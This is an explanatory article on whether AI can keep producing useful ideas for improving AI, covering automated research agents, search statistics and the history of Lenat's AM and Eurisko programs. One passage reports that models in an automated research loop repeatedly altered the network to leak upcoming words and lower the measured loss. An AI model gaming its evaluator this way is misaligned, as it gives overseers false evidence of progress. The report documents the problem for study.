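# Can AI systems keep producing useful ideas for improving AI?

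## What counts as a useful idea for improving AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from more computing power, more data and better methods. A better method starts as an idea, meaning a proposed change to how people build, train or run an AI system, stated precisely enough to test. People used to come up with nearly all such ideas. As of 2026, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also propose changes, write the code for them and run the experiments, sometimes for days. Better AI systems could find better ideas, which would lead to still better systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The ideas could also run out, as happens in many searches once the easy ones have been found. Researchers have been writing programs that look for new ideas since the 1970s, so there are about 50 years of attempts to learn from.

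Whether any of those attempts succeeded depends a good deal on what "useful" means. An idea can impress an expert but fail its first test, or pass that test but be useless on a model ten times the size.

### Training and measuring a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pre-training, a training program adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage accounts for most of the cost of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. Post-training then fits the model to particular uses. In one common form, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the model attempts problems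 with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the sort of text that led to right answers.

Hyper-parameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Validation loss is the model's prediction error on text left out of its training data, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand maths problems with known answers.

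### The research cycle

Research on these systems is a loop in which someone proposes an idea, implements it in code, tests it, and then chooses what to keep and what to try next. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a version of this loop that runs without people. A language model, the ideator, writes proposals in plain English. An executor turns each proposal into code and runs it on graphics processors. A fixed test program, the evaluator, then scores the result. In one of their two tasks, a 124-million-parameter model trains for 25 minutes and the evaluator measures its validation loss. In the other, the evaluator scores a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The scores go back to the ideator, which proposes the next batch.

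The loop can break at any of these points, and from outside the breakages look much the same: the best score stops moving.

Proposals are the hardest part to check because, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an idea's value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. In practice, models tend to propose obvious ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and collected 415 proposals for small experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious, and 44% of all the proposals matched follow-ups that models had listed after reading only the paper. These counts are rough because the judges were language models, but the tendency is clear. On one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked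 alone or as a team.

Test results also depend on the code, because a good idea with a broken implementation looks like a bad idea. In experiments by Si and colleagues, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas ran through to a valid result when Claude coded them, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did.

An idea can also score well on a test without being useful. While Si and colleagues were developing their pre-training task, models several times changed the network in a way that leaked upcoming words into the predictions, which lowers the loss without improving anything. The team had to rebuild the evaluator to prevent this. Human researchers make the more innocent mistake of comparing their method with a weak baseline. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that many papers had used as a baseline and made training up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate. A new method that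 beat the untuned recipe by the same factor was arguably no improvement over the tuned one.

In mid-2026, research agents (language models that plan, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps) looked weakest at the last step, choosing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days each and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after tests too small to settle anything. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers is a tiny sample, though when one task was repeated with a different model and different surrounding software, the agent went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kanke found something similar on a smaller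 scale. An agent's favourite among its own five proposals wasn't measurably better than the one it wrote first.

### Four grades of usefulness

The least demanding standard for a useful idea is that it sounds new, and language models meet it easily. In an experiment that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, expert reviewers gave AI-written research ideas an average novelty score of 5.64, compared with 4.84 for ideas by human researchers. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated in that experiment were distinct.

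A better idea is one that beats the current best method in one test. The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that do this. In the maths task of Si and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a stripped-down version of the standard post-training algorithm did better than the full one, and with careful tuning it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. This is a large gain, but only for one small model on one set of problems. The search also picked the winner by its score on those same problems, so a little of the margin may be luck. A held-out test, which the system neither saw nor optimised for during the search, would remove that doubt.

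An idea is more valuable still if it also works on larger models or other tasks. This can be hard to establish, as research on optimizers shows. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, and AdamW has been the default for years. Various papers reported rivals that trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, so the advantage seems to shrink toward zero as models grow. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the hyperparameters are adjusted for model size by the right rule. The two studies used different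 amounts of training data and different tuning, so both could be right about their own set-ups. Neither tested models near the size of the leading ones.

Some ideas look modest in small experiments but help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured compute multipliers, meaning how many times less computing a new method needs for the same result. Most of the changes they tested had multipliers below 2. The big exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Compared with the design it replaced, its multiplier was about 8 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one, and the researchers extrapolate to about 77 for the amounts of computing usual in 2017. An evaluator that ran only tiny experiments would have badly underrated it. Gains from different changes also overlap. Multiplying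 the separate multipliers for one set of changes gives 21.7, but the changes gave only 7.9 when combined.

The rarest kind of idea makes later ideas easier to find. It might improve the system that generates ideas, or halve the cost of an experiment so that a laboratory can run twice as many. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, was an early attempt at the first of these. It wrote its own heuristics (rules of thumb about which step is likely to be worth trying). An idea can also improve AI directly while making later ideas easier to find. For example, a compute multiplier for training usually makes experiments cheaper too, which speeds up the search for ideas to the extent that experiments were limiting it.

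Only ideas of this last kind can sustain progress by themselves. Any other idea gives its gain once, and the next one is as hard to find as before, or harder. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the quantity that matters the return on cognitive reinvestment and compares it with the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, which is the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Below one, the reaction dies away. The first reactor, in 1942, ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky means this only as an analogy, but it shows that a small difference around one can have a large effect, and that a reactor can produce plenty of neutrons while its factor is still below one.

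### Why more ideas bring less and less

A simple calculation shows why testing more ideas isn't enough. Suppose the payoffs of an ideator's proposals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) that never changes, and the program tests some number of independent ideas and keeps the best. The calculation gives the expected payoff of that best idea.

| Ideas tested | Best payoff if payoffs are normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Best payoff if payoffs are heavy-tailed (multiples of the smallest payoff) |
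|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

The normal column has no simple exact formula. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calculates the smaller cases numerically. For samples of up to 100 million, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the close approximation $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$, where $n$ is the number of ideas. This grows extremely slowly because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. The best of the first ten ideas is expected to be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The next 90 ideas raise that by about 1.0, the next 900 by 0.7, and the next 9,000 by 0.6. With a million ideas, it would reach about 4.9.

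Repeats lower the expected best, because the table's figures are for independent ideas. If 4,000 proposals contain only 200 distinct ones, the expected best drops from 3.6 to 2.7.

Improving the distribution of proposals helps far more than generating more of them. If an ideator's average proposal improves by one standard deviation, its best idea from 10 tries should be as good as its previous best from 100. Doubling the spread of the proposals without changing the average helps even more. The best of 100 is then five of the old standard deviations above the mean, higher than the old ideator could expect from a million tries. Training that raises the average idea but makes the ideas more alike can leave the best one no better than before.

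All this assumes a bell curve, on which huge payoffs almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but not negligible. The right-hand column uses a standard example, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a payoff larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$. (Here $\alpha$ is 2, which makes the standard deviation infinite, so the column uses a different unit.) *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), a paper about online marketplaces, proves that the expected best of $n$ draws grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 2, each tenfold increase in the number of ideas multiplies the expected best payoff by about 3.2. The return per idea still falls, since a hundred times as many ideas yield only ten times the payoff, but a long search stays worthwhile.

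*Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) applies the same contrast to the decision whether to stop searching. If the best result so far is 20, one more draw from a Pareto distribution with an average payoff of 2 should improve on it by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.0001 for a distribution with the same average payoff but a thin, exponential tail.

A few ideas seem to account for most of the past gains in AI. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. That fits a heavy-tailed distribution of idea value, though a handful of cases can't establish its shape. Even if the distribution is heavy-tailed, a particular person or model may not produce ideas from the tail. For example, a model that mostly proposes variants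 of published methods may miss the best ideas.

Heavy tails also make it harder to interpret a plateau, a stretch in which further effort brings little or no improvement. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) argues that, in research generally, if a few unpredictable discoveries supply much of the total value, any judgement based on a period with only a few of them is unreliable. A plateau may mean that the ideas have run out, or it may be the ordinary wait between two rare discoveries.

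### Good's argument and the forecasters

The idea that machines might repeatedly improve themselves is older than any program that tried it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good thought such a machine would exist by 2000.

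The date was wrong, and the argument also has a gap. It gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better successor, but doesn't establish how much better. If each step brings half the improvement of the one before, improvement can continue forever without the total ever exceeding twice the first step. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on a broad index of AI capability has lately made AI research about 9% more productive, and that this gain would have to be about 15% for progress to accelerate without growing inputs from outside. They add that the gain seems to be increasing.

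The forecasts depend largely on how useful AI-generated ideas are, and for how long. If the return passes the threshold and stays there, AI could improve much faster than it has so far, even with no more researchers or computing power. If it stays below, AI may still speed up research considerably, but progress will continue to depend on people and hardware. Salvaggio leans towards the second view, arguing that recent gains are strongest where a program can check the answer, and that being good at such tasks doesn't necessarily make a model good at deciding which tasks are worth doing. What happened to the agents of Kirgis and colleagues gives this objection some support, but it concerns models at one point in time, and much of AI research does consist of improving a measurable score.

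Three questions help in comparing programs as different as a discovery program of the 1970s and a research agent of 2026. The first is who chose the search space, meaning the set of changes the program could consider. People who supply a well-built starting point and a short list of promising settings to adjust have already done part of the discovery. The second is who or what scored the results. A proof checker, a benchmark and the program's own author are very different evaluators, and an ideator can learn to satisfy any of them without producing anything useful. The third is what happened as the run continued. Almost any ideator looks good early, because the first hundred draws from a fixed distribution yield most of the useful ideas it can produce. Only the later part of a run shows whether the ideas were getting better.

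## AM, a program that explored mathematics

AM was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s for his doctorate at Stanford University. It started from simple facts about sets, proposed new mathematical concepts and ranked them by how promising they looked. AM didn't try to improve AI, but it matters here because it worked well for a while and then got worse, and because Lenat spent years trying to work out why.

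### Concepts, tasks and heuristics

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that began with 115 concepts, such as set, list, union, equality and the composition of two operations. It had no numbers at first, and no notion of proof. It stored each concept as a frame, a form with about 25 labelled slots for things such as a definition, examples, generalizations and a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. Most slots were blank at the start. The program only filled in and checked slots, but this often meant creating a new concept with its own blank slots. The frame for prime numbers, for example, came to hold several definitions, the examples 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, the near misses 0 and 1, and a worth of 800.

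About 250 heuristics guided AM (the thesis lists 242). Some filled in a concept's slots directly. For instance, AM could find examples of primes by going through the numbers it already had. Other heuristics created concepts. If some but not most examples of X were also examples of Y, one heuristic defined a new concept for the things that were both. Others rated concepts or proposed tasks. When a concept had very few examples, one proposed generalizing it, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting.

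A couple of hundred concepts have about 4,000 blank slots between them, and each task took ten or twenty seconds, so the program could only get to a small fraction of them. It chose using an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. A task got onto the agenda only if some heuristic supplied a reason for it, and each reason had a strength from 0 to 1,000. Apart from scaling, the priority of a task was

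$$\sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \cdots}\;\times\;(0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)$$

where the $R$s are the strengths of the reasons, and $A$, $F$ and $C$ are the worths of the type of action (such as filling in), the slot and the concept. Squaring the strengths favours one good reason over several poor ones. Two reasons of strength 100 count for 141 together, less than a single reason of 200. The program took the top task, ran the heuristics attached to that concept and to the more general concepts above it, and returned to the agenda.

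AM rated its concepts by rules that Lenat had written, and Lenat then judged the results. There was no other check on how well the program was doing.

### From sets to prime numbers

The best run in the thesis lasted 256 tasks. The steps that led to prime numbers began at task 41, when AM searched for pairs of equal structures and found hardly any. The heuristic about rare examples then added a task to the agenda to generalize equality. One of the resulting relations held between any two structures of the same size.

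Next came an operation called Canonize, which constructs a standard form for each structure, so that two structures are the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. The standard form was a bag of Ts, one for each element. (A bag is an unordered collection that can contain repeats.) A set of three animals and a list of three letters both become a bag of three Ts. These bags are effectively whole numbers, and the user named them as such.

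AM produced arithmetic operations by restricting its old operations to these bags. Combining two bags is addition, and removing one from another is subtraction. AM first produced multiplication with an operation that builds new operations, and then in three other ways, including repeated addition. Because these definitions all gave the same results, the program assigned multiplication a high worth.

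Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and gives every bag of numbers with that product. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). Merging the bags gives the number's divisors. The program then applied a heuristic about extreme cases and collected the numbers with very few divisors. None had zero, only the number 1 had one, and many had two. Those with three, such as 49, were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. In another run that took much the same path, the program put the chance that this pattern was a coincidence below one in a thousand. It raised its interest rating for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user named these numbers primes.

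Soon afterwards AM conjectured that every number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in exactly one way, ignoring order, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It had tested this on only about 20 numbers and had no way to prove it. By applying the same steps to addition instead of multiplication, AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

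### What it found and where it got stuck

A run produced about 200 new concepts. Lenat counted about 25 of them as significant, about 100 as acceptable, and 60 or 70 as worthless. Nearly all the good ones were already well known. The closest thing to an original find was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat hadn't come across these numbers before and thought them a waste of time until the program found a pattern in their prime factors. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers and found the same pattern in 1915.

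Many of the worthless concepts came from combining operations regardless of what they meant. One operation tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a set. When composition got a high rating, AM composed it with itself, and then did the same with the result. A rule against such repetition prevented most of it, but near the end of the best run AM still spent 21 tasks in a row on useless compositions. It defined exponentiation, found no properties of it and dropped it. It never handled remainders or common divisors well, and its number theory went little further. Lenat counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

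AM's runs were short, which makes it harder to tell whether it had reached a plateau. A typical run took about an hour of computing time and stopped because the machine ran out of memory. But the results were already getting worse by then, as the concepts got further from the ones Lenat had supplied, so more memory probably wouldn't have helped much.

### Two explanations

In the thesis, Lenat blamed the heuristics. New concepts had few or no heuristics of their own, so by the time AM was working on numbers, it was relying on heuristics about objects in general. A mathematician who studies primes for a year learns which questions about them tend to be fruitful, but AM had almost no way to learn such things. Its heuristics were free-form code in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, and the program couldn't analyse or rewrite them. Lenat also thought that heuristics are mostly "compiled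 hindsight" and therefore hard to produce in advance. Even so, he guessed that the right ten heuristics about heuristics might be enough to fix the problem.

Lenat later built this diagnosis into a general account of how theories grow. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a learner repeatedly gathers data, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses and makes new definitions. AM did a version of this. In the revised account, the learner must also sometimes produce new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represents the subject.

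Producing new heuristics turned out to need far more than ten rules. Starting in 1976, Lenat tried applying AM's heuristics to each other, as he had applied them to mathematical concepts, but "the results were terrible". By 1983 he had a different explanation for AM's earlier success. *EURISKO* says that AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts.

AM defined each concept by a small program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets was, in English, "s is a set, and every element of s is a set". AM generalized this test by replacing one symbol, "set", with "list". The result, "s is a list, and every element of s is a list", defines another sensible concept, a list of lists.

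The same explanation can account for the step from equality to size. A program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements, then comparing the rest of the lists in the same way until both run out. Removing the check on first elements lets any two lists of the same length pass, while keeping only that check lets any two lists with equal first elements pass. AM's best run produced both relations, and the same-length relation led to numbers.

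Lisp has its roots in mathematical logic, so common mathematical functions are short programs in it, and a small change to one often produces another. But many heuristics had conditions or actions that ran to more than a page of code, and a small change to code that long usually breaks it. Lenat explained AM's decline the same way. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the changes that had worked on short definitions then produced fewer and fewer useful concepts. He wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

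If this is right, AM was worse off than an ideator that draws from a fixed distribution and gradually exhausts the good ideas in it. AM's distribution got worse as it went, because each layer of concepts made the next harder to reach by small changes. The two explanations are compatible, since better heuristics could in principle steer changes to long programs, but they suggest different remedies. One is to add more heuristics, and the other is to create a new vocabulary in which advanced concepts can be written as short programs again. Lenat came to think the second remedy was more powerful, and he designed a new language for expressing heuristics in Eurisko, a later program that wrote its own heuristics.

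### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Other researchers questioned whether AM had done what the thesis claimed. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of a bad habit in AI research, building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory they embody. In their introduction, reprinted in Partridge (1990), they describe how a complex program's performance can seem to confirm the researcher's theory of how it works, even when the program and the theory don't match in detail. In AM's case, they objected that the thesis didn't properly document some heuristics, that it was unclear how much the user had guided the program, and that some claims went beyond what the program did.

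Lenat agreed with the general complaint and conceded many of the details. The 242 heuristics in the thesis corresponded to about 150 rules in the code, some of them very large, because he had merged heuristics that worked together. He maintained that the control loop worked as he had described it, but said he had described the rules in too little detail. He also said that some of the parts the critics found obscure, where the program wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were central to why AM worked. The published reply, by Lenat and Brown, appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as the critique. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* emphasizes the role of representation and raises the question of "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. The question is a fair one for a bag of Ts, which is recognizable as a number mainly to people who already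 have the concept of number.

Most of the critique seems right, and the reply partly strengthens it. If AM's power came from the fit between Lisp and mathematics, then the thesis's theory that it came from the heuristics was at best incomplete. Ritchie and Hanna were criticizing this kind of mismatch between the theory and the program.

The claim that the user guided AM is partly right. Lenat says that AM had no help from the user in its best run, but the record of that run shows that the user supplied methods for calculating square roots, factorizations and divisors. AM had already defined these operations and only lacked efficient ways to carry them out, so nobody gave it the concept of a prime. The more important help was in the concepts AM started with. Lenat wrote in 1983 that "little significance can be attached" to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because it had started with bags, which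 are the natural way to represent the numbers one adds or multiplies.

The claim that the heuristics were general has better support. Lenat once gave AM a set of basic concepts from plane geometry, such as point, line, angle and triangle, without adding any heuristics. AM then defined congruent and similar triangles, and kept rediscovering a relation between triangles that has no common name. This is only one test, and Lenat judged it himself, but the result is hard to explain if the heuristics only encoded number theory.

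### The experiments nobody ran

The thesis includes several other experiments, in which Lenat changed part of AM and watched what happened.

| Change to AM | Result |
|---|---|
| Give every starting concept the same worth | Same major discoveries, about three times as slow |
| Keep every concept, old or new, at the same worth throughout | A delay that grew as the run went on, to about five times |
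| Pick at random from the top 20 or so tasks | About three times as much computing time per major discovery |
| Pick at random from every task ever proposed, with equal starting worths | At least a hundred times as slow |
| Remove the concept of equality | No numbers; many dull results about data structures |

The exact ratings evidently mattered little. It mattered more that AM had the right starting concepts and some way to keep most poor tasks away from the top of the agenda. But none of these experiments removed any heuristics, even though the thesis gives the heuristics most of the credit. Lenat considered removing heuristics but put it off. Each trial would have taken an hour or two of computing time, and he couldn't easily trace what each heuristic contributed because he had combined many of them in the code. This was the problem that Ritchie and Hanna complained about, and here it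 hindered the most important experiment.

The gap was still there 11 years later. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), a message to an online AI forum, called AM "a methodological failure". Dietterich counted three explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had given for its successes and failures. The first was the heuristics, the second was the fit with Lisp, and the third, from 1987, was that such programs need a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. Nobody had rigorously tested any of them. This is a little hard on Lenat, who at least kept looking for an explanation. Haase, in *Discovery Systems*, notes that this was unusual when AI researchers tended to leave old projects alone. But Dietterich was right that proposing a new explanation after each disappointment doesn't test any of them.

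Dietterich was testing a fourth explanation, that AM's operations for creating concepts, such as composing or inverting, generate a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search through it would do well. Heuristics would then save some time but not determine whether the search succeeded, and Lisp would be irrelevant because AM rarely changed the inside of a definition. The record of the best run partly supports this explanation. Most steps on the way to the primes combine, restrict or invert whole operations. But the step from equality to size seems to have changed the inside of a definition, and AM did not find numbers without the concept of equality.

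Dietterich's best evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, which applied a set of such operations by brute force. It produced addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and more, without operating on the internal form of any concept. In 1976 Lenat had suggested a similar test for AM, which was to rebuild it so that a mechanical generator proposed the concepts and the heuristics only filtered them, and then to remove the heuristics. Shen's results suggest that the program would still produce a good deal of arithmetic. But Dietterich doesn't list primes or unique factorization among the results, and someone still has to pick out what is worth keeping from a program that generates everything.

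## Eurisko, a program that wrote its own heuristics

Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to build a discovery program whose results would not get worse over time, as AM's had. He began it in 1976, and by 1983 he had tried it on mathematics, a war game, circuit design and its own code. Unlike AM, Eurisko could write new heuristics, which in principle could keep up with its discoveries as AM's had not. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat added some heuristics by hand, which raised the share slightly. He wanted the program to write its own, because otherwise a person might have to supply new ones for every new topic.

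### Heuristics that other heuristics could edit

In Eurisko, unlike in AM, every heuristic was a concept with its own frame, like "set" or "prime number", so one heuristic could work on another or even on itself. For example, one rule was to try generalizing any operation that had often been useful. A heuristic is a kind of operation, so the rule applied to heuristics too.

At first each heuristic had just one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and the code in them was too long to edit safely. Lenat gradually fixed this by finding steps that many heuristics shared and giving each step its own slot. For instance, many heuristics finished by printing something, so he made a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. He also split up the conditions. One slot held a quick check of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower check of whether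 it was, and another checked that there was enough time to run it. Over about six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three.

Everything in a given slot also did the same kind of job in the same format, which gave Eurisko some basis for making changes that would leave the rule working. Slots had frames too, and Eurisko could create new kinds of slot. When it was designing circuits, the slot for a device's parts sometimes held hundreds of entries. Eurisko had a heuristic for splitting any kind of slot that was much fuller than average, so it replaced the parts slot with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. On average, it created a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

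### How Eurisko edited a rule

Lenat gives the example of H12, a heuristic Eurisko had used many times. Because of that use, the rule about generalizing useful operations put a task on the agenda to generalize H12. When the task came up, another heuristic changed H12's quick relevance check, a list of conditions joined by AND, by replacing AND with OR. The new version, H12′, would pass the check if any one of the conditions held.

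Eurisko then tried H12′ and kept records. H12′ passed the quick check much more often than H12, but it was actually relevant no more often, and the check took about as long as before. The change had only produced false alarms, so Eurisko deleted H12′.

Eurisko then wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's condition, another was never to generalize the quick relevance check, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

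This is a real case of a program learning how to improve itself, but the gain is small. The new rules only kept Eurisko from repeating one kind of unhelpful edit, and didn't lead to any discovery.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spent a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following over 100 pages of rules about weapons, armour, fuel and engines. The battles involved little skill, so the better fleet usually won. A ship had about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, which allowed roughly $10^{50}$ designs. A fleet could have up to 100 ships.

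Lenat had never played the game. He typed 146 concepts into Eurisko, including "weapon", "damage", "meson gun" and three new heuristics for managing a simulated battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. This was close to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated to be the best, and most human players brought something similar.

Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and looked for differences that might explain the result. It wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it simulated battles between new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It also used the results to update its ratings of concepts. The energy gun's rating as a weapon fell from an initial 500 out of 1,000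 to 100, because enough armour made a ship immune to it.

At first the changes were random, but Eurisko soon developed rules that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour were better. It also developed a broader rule that the right choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

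Eurisko's strangest ship came from an accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that the enemy couldn't hit, round after round. Eurisko added a similar ship to its fleet, then looked for a design that could destroy such a ship in case an opponent had one. The resulting ship had no armour, the slowest possible engines, the best possible guidance computer and one huge, easily aimed weapon, and would have been useless against anything else.

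In a typical battle at the 1981 tournament, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost five of their own. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Most opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he was losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship in front, repair the others behind it and start again, as often as he liked. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

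The organizers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs during battle. According to Johnson, they published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko's new fleet was fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the old one, and it won too. The organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped competing.

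Lenat wrote that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of computing time, he went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the rest, and he removed faulty rules that would have wasted a great deal of time. The 60% is only his impression, but it means that a person did much of the evaluator's job throughout the search.

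There are other reasons not to make too much of the first win. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant had come close to the same idea. Eurisko also mostly found loopholes. For example, damage to a crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was open about this, and the win was still real because the simulated battles and the tournament used the same rules. But because the discoveries mostly exploited those rules, they were of little use outside the game.

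The second win is better evidence that Eurisko had learned something useful for later searches. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year, a week would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet. In 1982 Eurisko started with heuristics from the previous search, and the rule about near-extremes quickly led it to a ship with almost no defences, which proved decisive in the final. Lenat also knew the game better by then, so the old heuristics may not explain the whole speedup.

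### What it found elsewhere

In mathematics, Eurisko duplicated many of AM's results. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was that if you're going to use an inverse function even once, it's usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Lenat thought that Eurisko would have run better with this heuristic from the start. But to his disappointment, Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

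Eurisko also worked on its own code. In Lisp, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. Eurisko correctly conjectured that any two things that pass EQ also pass EQUAL. It then tried putting EQ in front of EQUAL, which helped more than it should have because EQUAL had a bug, which people then fixed. Eurisko also tried replacing EQUAL with EQ throughout its code. Most of these replacements introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

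The work on circuits used about ten times as much computing as the work on Traveller. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the best was a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. Eurisko also found a less practical design, a new memory cell that Lenat, quoted by Johnson, said would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

The best evidence that learned heuristics help came from a simulation of evolution. Animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. Eurisko looked for mutations that tended to occur together in improved animals and made them more likely to occur together in future. One animal got thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but went quite fast with the heuristics. His 1983 paper gives no figures for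 this, but it makes a kind of comparison that was missing for AM's heuristics and the Traveller fleets.

### Signs of stalling

Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic and describes his attempts as more and more successful, but several remarks in it suggest that Eurisko would have had trouble continuing to improve, especially without him. The paper doesn't contain a graph of results levelling off or a comparison of early and late heuristics.

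Lenat included general search methods in Eurisko, such as generating possibilities and testing them, or making small changes and keeping the improvements. Few of these rules ever led to a useful result, and their ratings were low. Writing a specific heuristic for each new situation was usually more efficient, so someone or something had to keep writing new ones.

Many of Eurisko's "new" concepts were old ones in a different form. This happened so often that Lenat added a check for duplicates. Counting Eurisko's ideas therefore overstates how much of the space of possible ideas it explored, as it does for modern language models, which also repeat proposals.

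Testing a heuristic also took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because a heuristic might have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone could tell whether it was any good. The successful heuristics therefore had to save a lot of work later in the run, enough to make up for the effort spent on the failures as well as on themselves. In mathematics, Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce heuristics and slots.

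Eurisko could improve the rules that its main control loop applied, but it failed at the most ambitious kind of self-improvement, which was rewriting the loop itself. Lenat had represented the loop as a set of concepts so that the program could change it, but the changes "always resulted in bugs". He blamed this on the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

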